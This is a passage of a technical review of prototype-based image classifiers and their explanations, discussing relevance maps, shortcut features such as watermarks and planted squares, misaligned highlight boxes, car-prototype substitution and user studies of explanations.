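Their argument is mathematical. Passing relevance down one layer amounts to multiplying it by a matrix, and because the rule ignores negative contributions, the matrix has no negative entries. Multiplying many such matrices together gradually erases differences in the starting point. Suppose a layer with two neurons always passes 60 per cent of a neuron's relevance to one input and 40 per cent to the other:

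| | All relevance starts at neuron A | All relevance starts at neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| After two layers | 0.52 and 0.48 | 0.48 and 0.52 |
| After three layers | 0.504 and 0.496 | 0.496 and 0.504 |

After three layers the two maps are almost the same, although they are supposed to explain different things. In a real example from Sixt and colleagues, the network VGG-16 produced practically identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same image. Convolutional layers slow the effect because each neuron connects to only a small area, but it was still considerable in ResNet-50.

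If the rule tends to highlight conspicuous details whichever prototype it starts from, the ten maps of the same sign are not independent evidence that all ten prototypes respond to the square. The maps for prototypes 6 and 8 are a reason for caution, since they also put some relevance on the square even though these prototypes reacted strongly to noise. A good result in a pixel-removal test would not settle the matter either, because maps of this kind can do well in such tests and still barely change when the network's parameters are randomised. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers an explanation of why this happens.

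However, PRP starts from each prototype's own best position, and the maps of different prototypes varied visibly on unmarked stop signs. Randomising the later layers of ProtoPNet would show how serious the problem is for PRP, but Gautam and colleagues report no such test. The accuracy figures after retraining are better evidence that the square had spread, because they do not depend on any map.

### The photographer's watermark

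PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images, contains an unintended shortcut. About one fifth of its horse images have a photographer's tag in the lower left corner. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* how LRP maps exposed the shortcut. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of image classifier. Both were highly accurate on horses, but the network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's maps highlighted the tag.

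They then confirmed this by editing the images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" prediction but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

Gautam and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on the same collection but left out the "person" class, because people appear in so many images of other classes. In ProtoPNet's own display, one horse prototype highlighted the lower left of a photograph of a horse galloping over grass, where the tag also appeared. A reader could not tell whether the model had matched the grass, the tag or both. The PRP map concentrated on the tag's letters. Other horse prototypes responded to the mouth, the legs, a rider or the background.

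The watermark is a more realistic case than the yellow square, and the shortcut seems to have been largely confined to a few prototypes. Four fifths of the horse images lack the watermark, so the model needed other cues anyway. But the evidence is weaker, because Gautam and colleagues did not cut out the watermark or paste it onto other images. Their claim that the ProtoPNet relied on it depends on the relevance maps alone. That reliance can't be taken for granted, since the deep network that Lapuschkin and colleagues tested had hardly used the watermark. However, *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports that a quite different neural network, trained to tell horse images from ordinary ImageNet photographs, did pick it up.

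### Sorting the training images instead

Gautam and colleagues could not remove the square by deleting prototypes, so they proposed removing the marked photographs from the training set and retraining. This requires finding those photographs first, and the existing method was SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), from Lapuschkin and colleagues. SpRAy computes one LRP map for each image of a class, shrinks the maps and links similar ones into a network. It then analyzes the links mathematically to split the maps into groups, and a person looks at each group to see what its maps have in common.

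On the horse images, SpRAy separated four strategies that the older classifier used. It relied on the horse with its rider, on hurdles and similar surroundings, on the tag in upright photographs, or on the tag in wide ones. SpRAy also showed that the deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the borders to make images square, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. People had missed this when they looked through the maps of all 20 classes.

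A ProtoPNet provides ten PRP maps per image, one for each prototype of the class. Gautam and colleagues treated these as ten views of the image and used multi-view clustering, which looks for a grouping that fits all the views. One of their methods, Co-Reg, groups the images by the links within each view and pushes the groupings to agree. Another, CoMVC, trains a neural network to combine the views. Each method had to sort the images into two groups, ideally marked and unmarked.

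The table gives averages over repeated runs, taken from the journal version. The second number in each cell is the F1 score for the marked group. This score has a maximum of 1 and is high only if the group includes most of the marked images and few others.

| Images with the square | SpRAy, one LRP map | SpRAy, ten PRP maps joined | CoMVC | Co-Reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the stop signs | 54.1%, 0.68 | 53.5%, 0.68 | 99.99%, 0.99 | 99.6%, 0.99 |
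| A fifth of the stop signs | 75.9%, 0.08 | 82.0%, 0.28 | 82.3%, 0.75 | 94.5%, 0.86 |
| Backdoor set | 83.2%, 0.21 | 85.7%, 0.30 | 66.9%, 0.76 | 99.4%, 0.98 |

Co-Reg did well on all three sets. SpRAy's respectable accuracy on the second set means little, because a method that called every image unmarked would be right 80 per cent of the time. Its F1 score of 0.68 on the first set also means little. When the researchers tried SpRAy on the maps of one prototype at a time, the best result also scored 0.68, even though it grouped all 696 marked images with 643 of the 696 unmarked ones.

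CoMVC was unreliable on the second set, where its accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Its F1 score on the backdoor set looks like an error. Co-Reg's figures imply that about one image in seven was marked, so CoMVC's accuracy of 67 per cent would limit its F1 score to about 0.5. The preprint reported much better single results for some methods, including an F1 score of 0.91 for SpRAy with LRP maps on the backdoor set. The average in the journal version is 0.21, although Gautam and colleagues still discuss the old figure in the text.

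They say SpRAy failed because it treats the maps as one long list of numbers, which ignores how the views of an image depend on one another. That may be right, but the comparison also put SpRAy at a disadvantage. It had to produce exactly two groups, whereas on the horse images it had put the photographs with the tag into two separate groups, depending on their shape. SpRAy also worked on a planted artefact in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), where it clearly split the maps of coloured digits if the model had learned the artefact. Clustering the photographs themselves would have been a useful control, since a bright yellow square in a fairly constant place might be easy to find without any relevance maps.

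Even if the split is perfect, a person still has to look at the two groups and decide which one contains the unwanted feature, and she might see no difference if the trace is invisible. Gautam and colleagues also name classes with several artefacts as an open problem. Neither version of the paper reports the accuracy of a ProtoPNet retrained on the cleaned images. The remedy can't be used for the model that recognised only 6.5 per cent of unmarked stop signs, because every stop sign in its training set had the square and removing the marked images would leave none.

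## Highlighted regions that miss what the prototype used

When Gautam and colleagues put a yellow square on stop signs, ProtoPNet's display highlighted areas beside the square. The display can also have the opposite error, highlighting a branch when the prototype matched the bird. Both errors come from how the software maps a grid position back to pixels.

### What one grid position sees

On a 224 by 224 pixel image with a 7 by 7 grid, each grid position lies over a 32 by 32 pixel square. ProtoPNet enlarges the activation map as if each score came only from the pixels in its square. But a convolutional layer computes each value from a small neighbourhood of the previous layer, often 3 by 3 positions. The area of the image that can affect a value is called its receptive field, and it grows with every such layer.

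Suppose a backbone first turned each of the 49 squares into a vector separately, then applied three 3 by 3 layers to the grid:

| Layers applied | Receptive field of the central position | Receptive field of a corner position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 by 32 pixels | 32 by 32 pixels |
| One | 96 by 96 | 64 by 64 |
| Two | 160 by 160 | 96 by 96 |
| Three | 224 by 224 | 128 by 128 |

After three layers, the central position can depend on every pixel in the image. Real backbones have many more layers, so their receptive fields are already large by the last grid. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) measured the mean receptive field, the average share of the image that can affect one grid position. It was 100 per cent for most backbones in earlier prototype models and lowest for VGG-19, at about 70 per cent. ProtoPNet's display draws a box around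 the top 5 per cent of pixels, so the score may depend on an area many times larger than the box.

After two layers, the receptive field of the position in row 2, column 6 reaches back to column 4. If the square beneath that position shows a branch and the bird's head is in column 4, the position's vector can encode the head, and a head prototype may match best there. The box then surrounds the branch, and an auditor wrongly suspects that the model recognises the species by its perch. If the head is instead in column 6 and a sticker is in column 4, the prototype may match because of the sticker, but the box surrounds the head and gives the auditor no reason to look at the sticker. ProtoPNet's training doesn't rule out either case.

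Carmichael and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment in which the rows and columns of the grid are swapped after the last layer of the backbone. ProtoPNet uses only each prototype's highest score, wherever it occurs, so every prediction would stay the same. But a box at row 2, column 6 would move to row 6, column 2, on the other side of the photograph. The box is therefore not part of the model's computation, although the similarity score is, as ProtoPNet's designers stressed.

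According to Xu-Darme and colleagues, ProtoPNet's original code calculates the receptive fields but never uses them. They add that several later models, including ProtoPool, build on the same code and may therefore have the same fault.

A receptive field contains all the pixels that can affect a score, but most of them may have very little influence, so a prototype does not necessarily depend on the whole image even when its receptive field covers it. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested this by masking the pixels that PRP ranked as most relevant. For a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, the average score fell below a fifth of its original value before they had masked 2 per cent of the image. With VGG-19, the same drop required masking around 7 per cent, even though VGG-19 has a smaller theoretical receptive field. These results show that the masked pixels were necessary for a high score, but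 not that they were sufficient.

### Changing only what lies outside the box

If the highlighted box contains everything the prototype used, changing the rest of the photograph should not affect the match score. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) turned this into a test in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. They use the term "spatial misalignment" for cases where pixels outside the box affect the score.

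For each test photograph of a bird, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the top 10 per cent of its enlarged map. This box is more generous than ProtoPNet's usual 5 per cent. They then computed noise that would lower the prototype's score as far as possible, using the same search method as Hoffmann and colleagues, but changed only pixels outside the box. They compared the two versions of the photograph in four ways:

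- Activation change is the percentage by which the prototype's highest score falls.
- Location change is 1 minus the overlap between the old and new boxes, where overlap means their shared area divided by the area they cover together. If a box 64 pixels wide slides sideways by 32 pixels, the overlap is one third and the location change is 67 per cent.
- Rank change is the number of additional prototypes from wrong classes that now score higher than the attacked prototype.
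- Accuracy change is the drop in the share of photographs that the model classifies correctly.

The tests covered ProtoPNet, ProtoPool, TesNet and ProtoTree, all with a ResNet-34 backbone. TesNet measures similarity by projecting patch vectors onto prototypes, and ProtoTree sends an image down a decision tree with a prototype at each fork. The table also includes the best version of each model after a correction to its training.

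| Model and training | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy before noise | Accuracy after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, ordinary | 23.7% | 24.0% | 13.5 | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, corrected | 1.7% | 8.5% | 1.6 | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| TesNet, ordinary | 3.4% | 16.0% | 2.9 | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet, corrected | 0.1% | 9.0% | 0.4 | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool, ordinary | 11.2% | 31.8% | 4.5 | 80.8% | 76.0% |
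| ProtoPool, corrected | 8.4% | 30.0% | 4.1 | 81.2% | 77.4% |
| ProtoTree, ordinary | 6.5% | 27.7% | 12.7 | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, corrected | 1.7% | 20.7% | 6.2 | 82.9% | 78.0% |

Changes outside the box lowered the score of an ordinary ProtoPNet's best prototype by almost a quarter, so the box does not contain everything that matters. This is a worst case, like the attack that moved a head to the stomach, but Sacha and colleagues allowed stronger noise. Their limit was a total change of 0.4 per value, which is about 13 times the limit in the earlier attack if their colour values run from 0 to 1.

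The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence of misalignment than it seems, because the noise may also damage other prototypes' matches. The area outside one prototype's box usually contains much of the bird, including parts that other prototypes are supposed to match. TesNet's results fit this explanation. Its attacked prototype lost only 3.4 per cent of its score, yet accuracy fell by almost six percentage points. With a VGG-16 backbone, the prototype lost 1.0 per cent and accuracy fell from 79.3 to 72.6 per cent.

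Activation change is also hard to compare between models, because they convert distance into similarity in different ways. Suppose the noise raises the squared distance between a patch and a prototype from 0.01 to 0.02. With ε = 0.0001, ProtoPNet's logarithmic score falls from 4.61 to 3.93, or by 15 per cent. ProtoTree computes similarity as exp(−d²), which falls by only 1 per cent. ProtoTree's lower figure is therefore not evidence that its boxes are more accurate. Sacha and colleagues also suspect that TesNet's good results come from its similarity measure, because the results hardly changed when they removed the special loss terms from its training.

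Switching ProtoPNet's backbone to VGG-16 also reduced its activation change from 23.7 to 7.0 per cent, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to VGG-16's narrower receptive field.

### Training the score to stay inside its box

The correction has two parts. In the first, the model processes every training image twice. After the first pass, the software picks a random prototype of the correct class and blacks out all of the image except the area covered by the top 10 per cent of that prototype's enlarged activation map. The second pass produces a new activation map from what remains, and an added loss term penalises any difference between the two maps. This increases training time by about 40 per cent.

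The other, much simpler part covers or disturbs one to six random rectangles in half of the training images. Each rectangle is 10 to 50 per cent as wide and as high as the image. A prototype that depends on several parts of the image that are far apart will then often fail to match, so training favours more local features.

For ProtoPNet on birds, the random rectangles alone produced most of the improvement, cutting activation change from 23.7 to 5.0 per cent and raising ordinary accuracy from 76.4 to 78.6 per cent. On photographs of cars, though, they had almost no effect, with activation change at 28.4 per cent without them and 28.3 per cent with them. Adding the loss term at its highest weight brought activation change down to 1.3 per cent without meaningfully reducing ordinary accuracy. Neither the rectangles nor the loss term is therefore reliable alone. ProtoPool barely improved with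 any combination of the two.

Sacha and colleagues tested the correction on ordinary images of birds and cars, not on images with a planted shortcut. The correction might well have helped with the yellow square, by discouraging a prototype next to the square from encoding it. It would do little about compression. The trace is inside the box as well as outside, so a model can pass the test perfectly and still match a head partly by its trace.

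### Tracing a match back to its pixels

Sacha and colleagues kept the box and trained the model to fit it. Carmichael and colleagues instead drew the exact receptive field of the matching grid position. Their model, PixPNet, comes with an algorithm that traces connections through the backbone to find every pixel that can affect a given position. To draw a full map, the software assigns each position's score to all the pixels in its receptive field and uses the highest score where fields overlap.

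With an ordinary backbone, an accurate highlight would often cover the entire photograph. PixPNet therefore limits the receptive field by using shallower networks or taking the grid from an earlier layer. The table gives accuracy on bird photographs that were not cropped to the bird, and the width of a square with the same area as the receptive field in a 224-pixel image.

| Backbone | Mean receptive field | Width of equivalent square | Accuracy |
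|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt, third stage | 100% | 224 pixels | 81.8% |
| VGG-19, last stage | 70.4% | 188 pixels | 80.1% |
| VGG-16, last stage | 52.5% | 162 pixels | 79.8% |
| VGG-13, last stage | 33.5% | 130 pixels | 78.1% |
| VGG-13, one stage earlier | 9.7% | 70 pixels | 75.3% |

Accuracy falls by 6.4 points from the top row to the bottom, partly because the networks differ. Taking the grid one stage earlier within the same network lowered accuracy by about three points for each of VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19. Carmichael and colleagues call their models competitive with other prototype models, which is fair for the upper rows. They also found that the published code of ProtoPNet and its main successors lets test-set accuracy influence training, so the older figures may be slightly too high.

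The trade-off looks worse if the aim is a region the size of a bird's head. With the 52.5 per cent receptive field, a match traces back to about half the photograph, which can include the head, the wings and the branch. Only the smaller receptive fields come close to isolating a part. Carmichael and colleagues nevertheless say that all their versions localise to parts of an object, even the one with a receptive field of 100 per cent.

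They checked their maps with Gautam and colleagues' test, which starts from random pixels and restores the photograph's own pixels, most relevant first. With the earlier stage of VGG-13, the similarity score returned to its original value after they restored 13.0 per cent of the pixels in the order given by the new map, compared with 84.1 per cent for the enlarged map. PRP beat the enlarged map on a ResNet-18, needing 25.4 per cent of the pixels against 96.8, but did slightly worse on a ResNet-50, needing all of them against 97.8 per cent. Gautam and colleagues had found PRP clearly better, so its advantage seems to depend on the network.

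PixPNet guarantees that pixels outside the receptive field did not influence the score, so an auditor can rule out a sticker that lies there. But its map doesn't show which pixels inside the field mattered. A small receptive field therefore protects well against a shortcut elsewhere in the image, but not against one that overlaps the part.

### Background that the prototype did not rely on

A box can hide a shortcut, but Xu-Darme and colleagues found that it can also make a prototype appear to use a shortcut when it doesn't. They compared three ways of highlighting a prototype's match: enlarging the similarity map, PRP and SmoothGrad. They applied these to ProtoPNet, trained on photographs cropped to the bird, and to ProtoTree, trained on full photographs. ProtoTree's display keeps only the best-matching grid position and sets all others to zero before enlarging the map.

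The bird collection includes an outline of the bird in every photograph, so matches that seemed to show only background could be counted. A match counted as background if less than 5 per cent of the pixels a method ranked highest (the top 2 per cent) lay on the bird. In each cell below, the first figure is for the prototypes and the second for the matching patches in test photographs.

| Model and backbone | Enlarged map | SmoothGrad | PRP |
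|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4% / 51.9% | 8.7% / 14.5% | 0.5% / 0.5% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.0% / 8.8% | 1.0% / 6.1% | 1.3% / 8.0% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 15.4% / 23.3% | 11.4% / 19.9% | 10.0% / 16.6% |

Someone auditing this ProtoTree with its own display would conclude that about 70 of its prototypes, over a third, had learned branches, water or sky, but according to PRP only one had. An auditor who trusted the display might delete dozens of useful prototypes, or reject the model for a bias it does not have.

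This mistake can also shape what researchers believe about a whole family of models. Elhadri and colleagues, citing the original ProtoPNet and ProtoTree papers, write that early prototype models tended to learn background because of biases in their data. But for ProtoTree, Xu-Darme and colleagues' figures suggest that much of the apparent background came from the way the regions were highlighted.

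The masking test supports them. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, the shorter version of the study, adds random maps for comparison. On its scale, 1 means masking the top-ranked pixels left the similarity score unchanged. For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, the enlarged maps scored 0.98 and the random maps 0.99, so the display was hardly better than chance at finding pixels that mattered. PRP scored 0.78. For ProtoPNet with the same backbone on cropped birds, the enlarged maps scored 0.39 and the random maps 0.77. Xu-Darme and colleagues think cropping explains much of the smaller error, since even a misplaced box will usually land on the bird when the bird fills the picture.

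Still, the figure of 0.5 per cent is probably too reassuring. Two per cent of a 224-by-224-pixel image is about 1,000 pixels, and only 50 of them have to lie on the bird for a match to pass. A prototype could depend mostly on a branch and still count as showing the bird. In the pictured example, Xu-Darme and colleagues say only that the model was also taking the bird into account, not that it ignored the branch. PRP may also make the model look better than it is, because the backbone rule that Sixt and colleagues criticised could make PRP's maps highlight the bird whatever the prototype encodes.

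SmoothGrad does not use that rule, and it still reduced the apparent background among ProtoTree's prototypes from 35.4 to 8.7 per cent. It therefore seems safe to conclude that the display exaggerates background, though the true amount remains uncertain. Some of the background may be real, because every method assigned at least 10 per cent of the prototypes to background in the ProtoPNet with VGG-19, despite the cropping. A more direct test, which would not depend on any map, would use the outlines to replace everything behind the bird and measure how much each similarity score changed.

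Xu-Darme and colleagues also point out that a match located on the bird may still depend on a feature nobody can understand, so a better map corrects only the location.

### Transformers and newer tests

Vision transformers do not solve this problem by design, and in one respect they make it worse, because every token in a standard transformer can take in information from every other token from the first layer on. The receptive field therefore covers the whole image almost immediately. Carmichael and colleagues list a receptive field of 100 per cent for two early transformer-based prototype models, ProtoPFormer and ViT-NeT. ProtoViT's sub-prototypes mark regions more neatly than a rectangle does, but the highlighted tokens may contain information from elsewhere in the image, so the neat outline could make readers more confident than they should be.

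Some ordinary transformers have registers, extra tokens that store information about the whole image so that the patch tokens don't have to. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) warns that attention maps from such models can look cleaner and still be uninformative. If the token used for classification draws mainly on the registers, a map of its attention to the patches leaves out most of what it used. Prototype models that compare patch tokens directly might still benefit from registers, because those tokens would need to store less information about distant parts of the image.

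*Locality-Attending Vision Transformer* (Hajimiri, Beizaee and colleagues, 2026) adds a bell-shaped weighting to the attention mechanism so that each token attends more to its neighbours. The change is meant to improve segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object, while keeping the model's ability to use the whole image. In a prototype model it could make matches more local, but it would not guarantee, as PixPNet does, that pixels outside a certain area have no influence.

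For prototype models themselves, progress is clearer in testing. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* extends Sacha and colleagues' measures by tracking the highlighted box and the underlying activation map separately. If the box moves but the best-matching grid position stays the same, the drawing is at fault and a better display can fix it. If the best-matching position moves, the model has changed its match. *ProtoQuant* (2026), a newer prototype design, includes Sacha and colleagues' test in its evaluation alongside accuracy. But Elhadri and colleagues still count spatial misalignment among the field's open problems, including in medical images.

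## Bird species recognised from car prototypes, and what people notice

An accurate highlight shows where a prototype matched, but readers also rely on the picture of the prototype itself, which projection takes from a training image. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested how much a model's accuracy depends on the source of these pictures by giving a bird classifier prototypes taken from photographs of cars.

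### Replacing bird parts with car parts

They first trained ProtoViT in the usual way on the 200 bird species of CUB-200-2011. Then they ran photographs from Stanford Cars, a collection of 196 car models, through the bird-trained backbone. For each of ProtoViT's 2,000 prototypes, they found the most similar group of tokens in any car photograph and replaced the prototype with those tokens' vectors. They then fine-tuned the model for ten epochs (passes through the training photographs), a third as many as in the original training.

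Fine-tuning can make up for much of the loss from replacing bird prototypes with car prototypes. Suppose a bird prototype has an average similarity of 3.6 to its own species and 1.2 to the others, and its car replacement has 3.0 and 1.4. The gap shrinks from 2.4 to 1.6, but raising the class weight by half restores the gap's original effect on the class scores.

Baniecki and Biecek compared this with a simpler method, which uses car photographs in the projection step during training. ProtoViT projects a prototype only onto images of its own class, so they assigned the car photographs to the bird species at random, which left only a small fraction of them available to each prototype. They also repeated the substitution with 2,044 photographs of 13 bird species not in the bird collection. The table gives average accuracy on test photographs of birds over five runs.

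| Backbone | Original bird prototypes | Unfamiliar birds substituted | Cars substituted | Cars used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 74.5% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% | 77.1% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% | 68.6% |

With the CaiT backbone, the model lost only 1.5 percentage points when all its prototypes came from cars. DeiT-Tiny, the smallest backbone, lost 6.7 points. Prototypes from pictures of unfamiliar birds worked hardly better than those from cars, although the car collection is several times larger and so offered more candidates for a close match.

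The resulting explanations look absurd. The model with the DeiT-Small backbone recognised a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because the bird's eye matched a car headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes matched black wings to black car doors, or orange plumage to orange paintwork.

### What follows from the substitution

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that the experiment reveals the "inherent uninterpretability" of prototype-based networks. It supports the narrower claim that good accuracy is no evidence that the prototype images are meaningful. It also weakens the case for projection. Ma and colleagues argued that a prototype without projection is an arbitrary vector, but every car prototype is the exact vector of a real image patch and is still irrelevant to birds. Projection helps a reader only if the images are relevant and the match depends on something the reader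 can see in them.

The search began with finished bird prototypes and looked for the closest car vectors, so the replacements kept much of what the originals encoded. The model's ability to recognise birds with these replacements therefore does not show that normally trained prototypes are meaningless. If a prototype responds to orange, an orange car door may be an accurate picture of it. Nauta and colleagues' prototype for webbed feet responded mainly to the colour red, and a picture of a red car might have misled readers less.

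The accuracy may also come mostly from the class weights. Each photograph produces 2,000 similarity scores, and a linear layer might classify birds fairly well from these even if the prototypes were arbitrary. The last column of the table suggests that this is not the full explanation. Its prototypes also came from cars but were chosen from a much narrower set, and accuracy was between 6.5 and 11.2 points lower than with the closest car vectors. Closeness to the original prototypes therefore seems to matter. Substituting random vectors, followed by the same fine-tuning, would show how much.

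The substitution attack requires full access to the model, and anyone who sees whole photographs of cars will notice it. Baniecki and Biecek point out that it might be hard to discover when only small patches are shown. Substituting unfamiliar birds seems more worrying in practice, because every picture then shows a plausible bird part, and only someone who knows the species would see that the part belongs to the wrong species.

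PIP-Net has no projection step and no stored prototype vectors, so this substitution is impossible. But people understand each prototype by looking at image patches that score highly for it, and someone could take those patches from car photographs instead without changing any predictions.

Baniecki and Biecek also found that a prototype model's explanation can conceal a trigger that an attacker has planted.

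### The same best match, different predictions

Even if every picture is a fair one, a reader sees only a few of the matches that produced the class scores. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary model that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five prototypes and sees two images:

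| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity in image A | Similarity in image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For image A, the emperor penguin scores 47 points and the royal penguin 115. For image B, the emperor scores 137 and the royal again scores 115. The best match in both images is a royal penguin beak, with a similarity of 8. If the model displays only this match, its explanation for "royal penguin" also fits image B, which it classifies as an emperor.

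Soria and colleagues therefore look for a set of similarities that is sufficient to guarantee the prediction, which they call an abductive latent explanation. For an image with predicted class c, a set E of statements about similarities qualifies if the following holds:

for every possible image x: if all the statements in E are true of x, the model predicts c for x

The set is minimal if dropping any of its statements breaks the guarantee. Earlier researchers sought such guarantees for sets of pixels, but finding them takes a lot of computation, and a list of pixels means little to a reader.

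The simplest version lists prototypes in order of similarity and stops once the prediction is certain. Each addition also limits the scores of the unlisted prototypes, since none can be higher than the lowest score on the list. In image A, listing only the royal beak leaves the other four scores anywhere between 0 and 8. In the worst case, the emperor would get 216 points and the royal penguin 120, so the prediction isn't guaranteed. Adding the emperor neck patch, which scores 3, caps the remaining three scores at 3. The worst case is now 81 points for the emperor and 95 for the royal penguin, so the prediction is guaranteed.

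So image A needs two matches, one of which counts against the predicted class. The reader has to know that the emperor neck patch matched only weakly. The same calculation gives four of the five for image B.

Another version lists the similarity between a prototype and a particular grid position, and uses geometry to bound the similarities it doesn't list. If a patch vector is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch vector must be at a distance between 4 and 6 from the second. By ProtoPNet's formula, its similarity to the second prototype is then between 0.03 and 0.06.

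### How many matches a guarantee needs

*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to models with other similarity measures and counted the statements needed for trained classifiers. The table shows the average number of prototypes in the version that lists them from highest to lowest similarity. The Gaussian model is a ProtoPNet in which each prototype also has its own spread.

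| Model | 200 bird species | 102 kinds of flower | Breeds of cat and dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 314 | 199 | 99 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 95 | 257 | 63 |
| TesNet | 58 | 295 | about 16 |
| PIP-Net | 18 | 135 | 131 |
| ProtoPool | 67 | not trained | not trained |

(The TesNet figure for cats and dogs is a conversion from the reported share of 4.4 per cent, assuming ten prototypes for each of the 37 breeds.)

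A ProtoPNet for birds usually displays the ten prototypes of the predicted class. The guarantee takes about thirty times as many, and no reader will compare 314 pairs of pictures for one photograph. PIP-Net needs far fewer on birds, partly because most of its class weights are zero. These figures are averages, and the number varies widely between photographs, with a standard deviation of 218 for ProtoPNet and 38 for PIP-Net on birds. Listing individual grid positions usually made the explanations longer, although one such method reduced the average for TesNet on flowers from 295 statements to 187. For ProtoPNet on birds, the better of two such methods needed 1,349 statements on average and took about 40 minutes per photograph.

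For PIP-Net, the method starts from the prototypes with a non-zero weight for the predicted class, which give that class's exact score, and then adds only the prototypes needed to rule out the other classes. On cats and dogs, this reduced the average number of prototypes from 131 to 30.

These sets may be larger than real images require, because the guarantee covers every combination of scores within the limits, including combinations that no photograph produces. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, used a less demanding test. They kept only the highest-scoring prototypes for each bird photograph and checked whether the model's prediction stayed the same. With ten prototypes, ProtoPNet's prediction usually did, but ProtoPool's did for only 12 per cent of the photographs. Keeping 100 of ProtoPool's 202 prototypes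 raised this to 39 per cent.

The ProtoPool results are hard to reconcile. If 67 prototypes are enough on average to guarantee the prediction, keeping 100 should preserve it for most photographs, because the guarantee holds even when all the other scores are zero. Each group trained its own ProtoPool, and the models may have differed a lot, so neither number should be taken as a fixed property of the design.

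A sufficient set solves the problem of omitted matches but not that of hidden features, because it guarantees that certain scores lead to a certain prediction, whatever produced the scores. The guarantee would still hold if all 314 matches in a ProtoPNet explanation depended partly on a compression trace, or if a bird classifier used car prototypes.

### Convincing explanations for wrong predictions

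In *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied how nearly 1,000 participants interpreted such explanations. The experiments covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and two methods that produce heatmaps: GradCAM, which highlights the regions that influenced an ordinary network, and BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

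In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. For ProtoPNet, they also rated how similar each image region was to its prototype. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and had to choose the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the class names and used bird species that few people can tell apart, so participants would have to rely on the explanations.

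The researchers simplified the explanations after pilot studies. For ProtoPNet, they left out most of the technical details and showed mainly the pairs of matching regions. The ProtoTree had 511 decision nodes, so participants saw the model's path almost to the end and made only the last two decisions themselves, judging whether each prototype was present in the image. These two decisions led them to one of four species.

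Participants found 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, which Kim and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias. When choosing among four predictions, participants were right only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Kim and colleagues report these figures as findings about visual explanations in general, not just ProtoPNet. They also found that people's similarity judgements differed from the similarities computed by the two prototype models, as Hoffmann and colleagues had argued from a few examples.

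The distinction task is stronger evidence because participants see the alternatives side by side. Otherwise, they may call an explanation convincing out of politeness or because they have nothing to compare it with. The explanations contained some useful information, since 40 per cent is better than chance, but they were a poor guide to which prediction was correct. Participants still valued them, and wanted a model without explanations to be between 6.2 and 10.9 per cent more accurate before they would switch to it.

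Shortcuts are probably harder to notice than the errors in this study, because when a prediction is wrong, the reader may see a mismatch between the test bird and the prototypes. In the compression experiment, the matched parts looked alike.

### Criticism of HIVE

Davoodi and colleagues raised several objections to HIVE. It included only two part-prototype models and tested them on one image collection. Its fine-grained ratings are unreliable when people disagree about what the options mean. It used class labels to judge the quality of bird prototypes, although participants probably knew little about the 200 species. It showed ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can include much more than the region that matched. It also grouped the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, so participants did not follow the model's calculation.

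The objection to the rectangles is strong, because a participant who rejects a match may be rejecting the drawn rectangle rather than the match itself. The objection to ratings applies to the agreement task but not to the distinction task, where participants chose an answer. Kim and colleagues picked the birds because most participants would not know them. They wanted to find out whether an explanation helps someone who can't already solve the task, so ornithologists would have been less suitable participants.

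### Clear prototypes, unconvincing matches

Davoodi and colleagues tested six part-prototype models, all with a ResNet-18 backbone. As a baseline, they included ACE, which groups similar image segments into concepts without training a classifier. The images came from the bird and car collections and from seven ImageNet groups of cats, dogs and related animals, such as foxes and wolves. They outlined the area where the activation was above 70 per cent instead of marking it with a rectangle.

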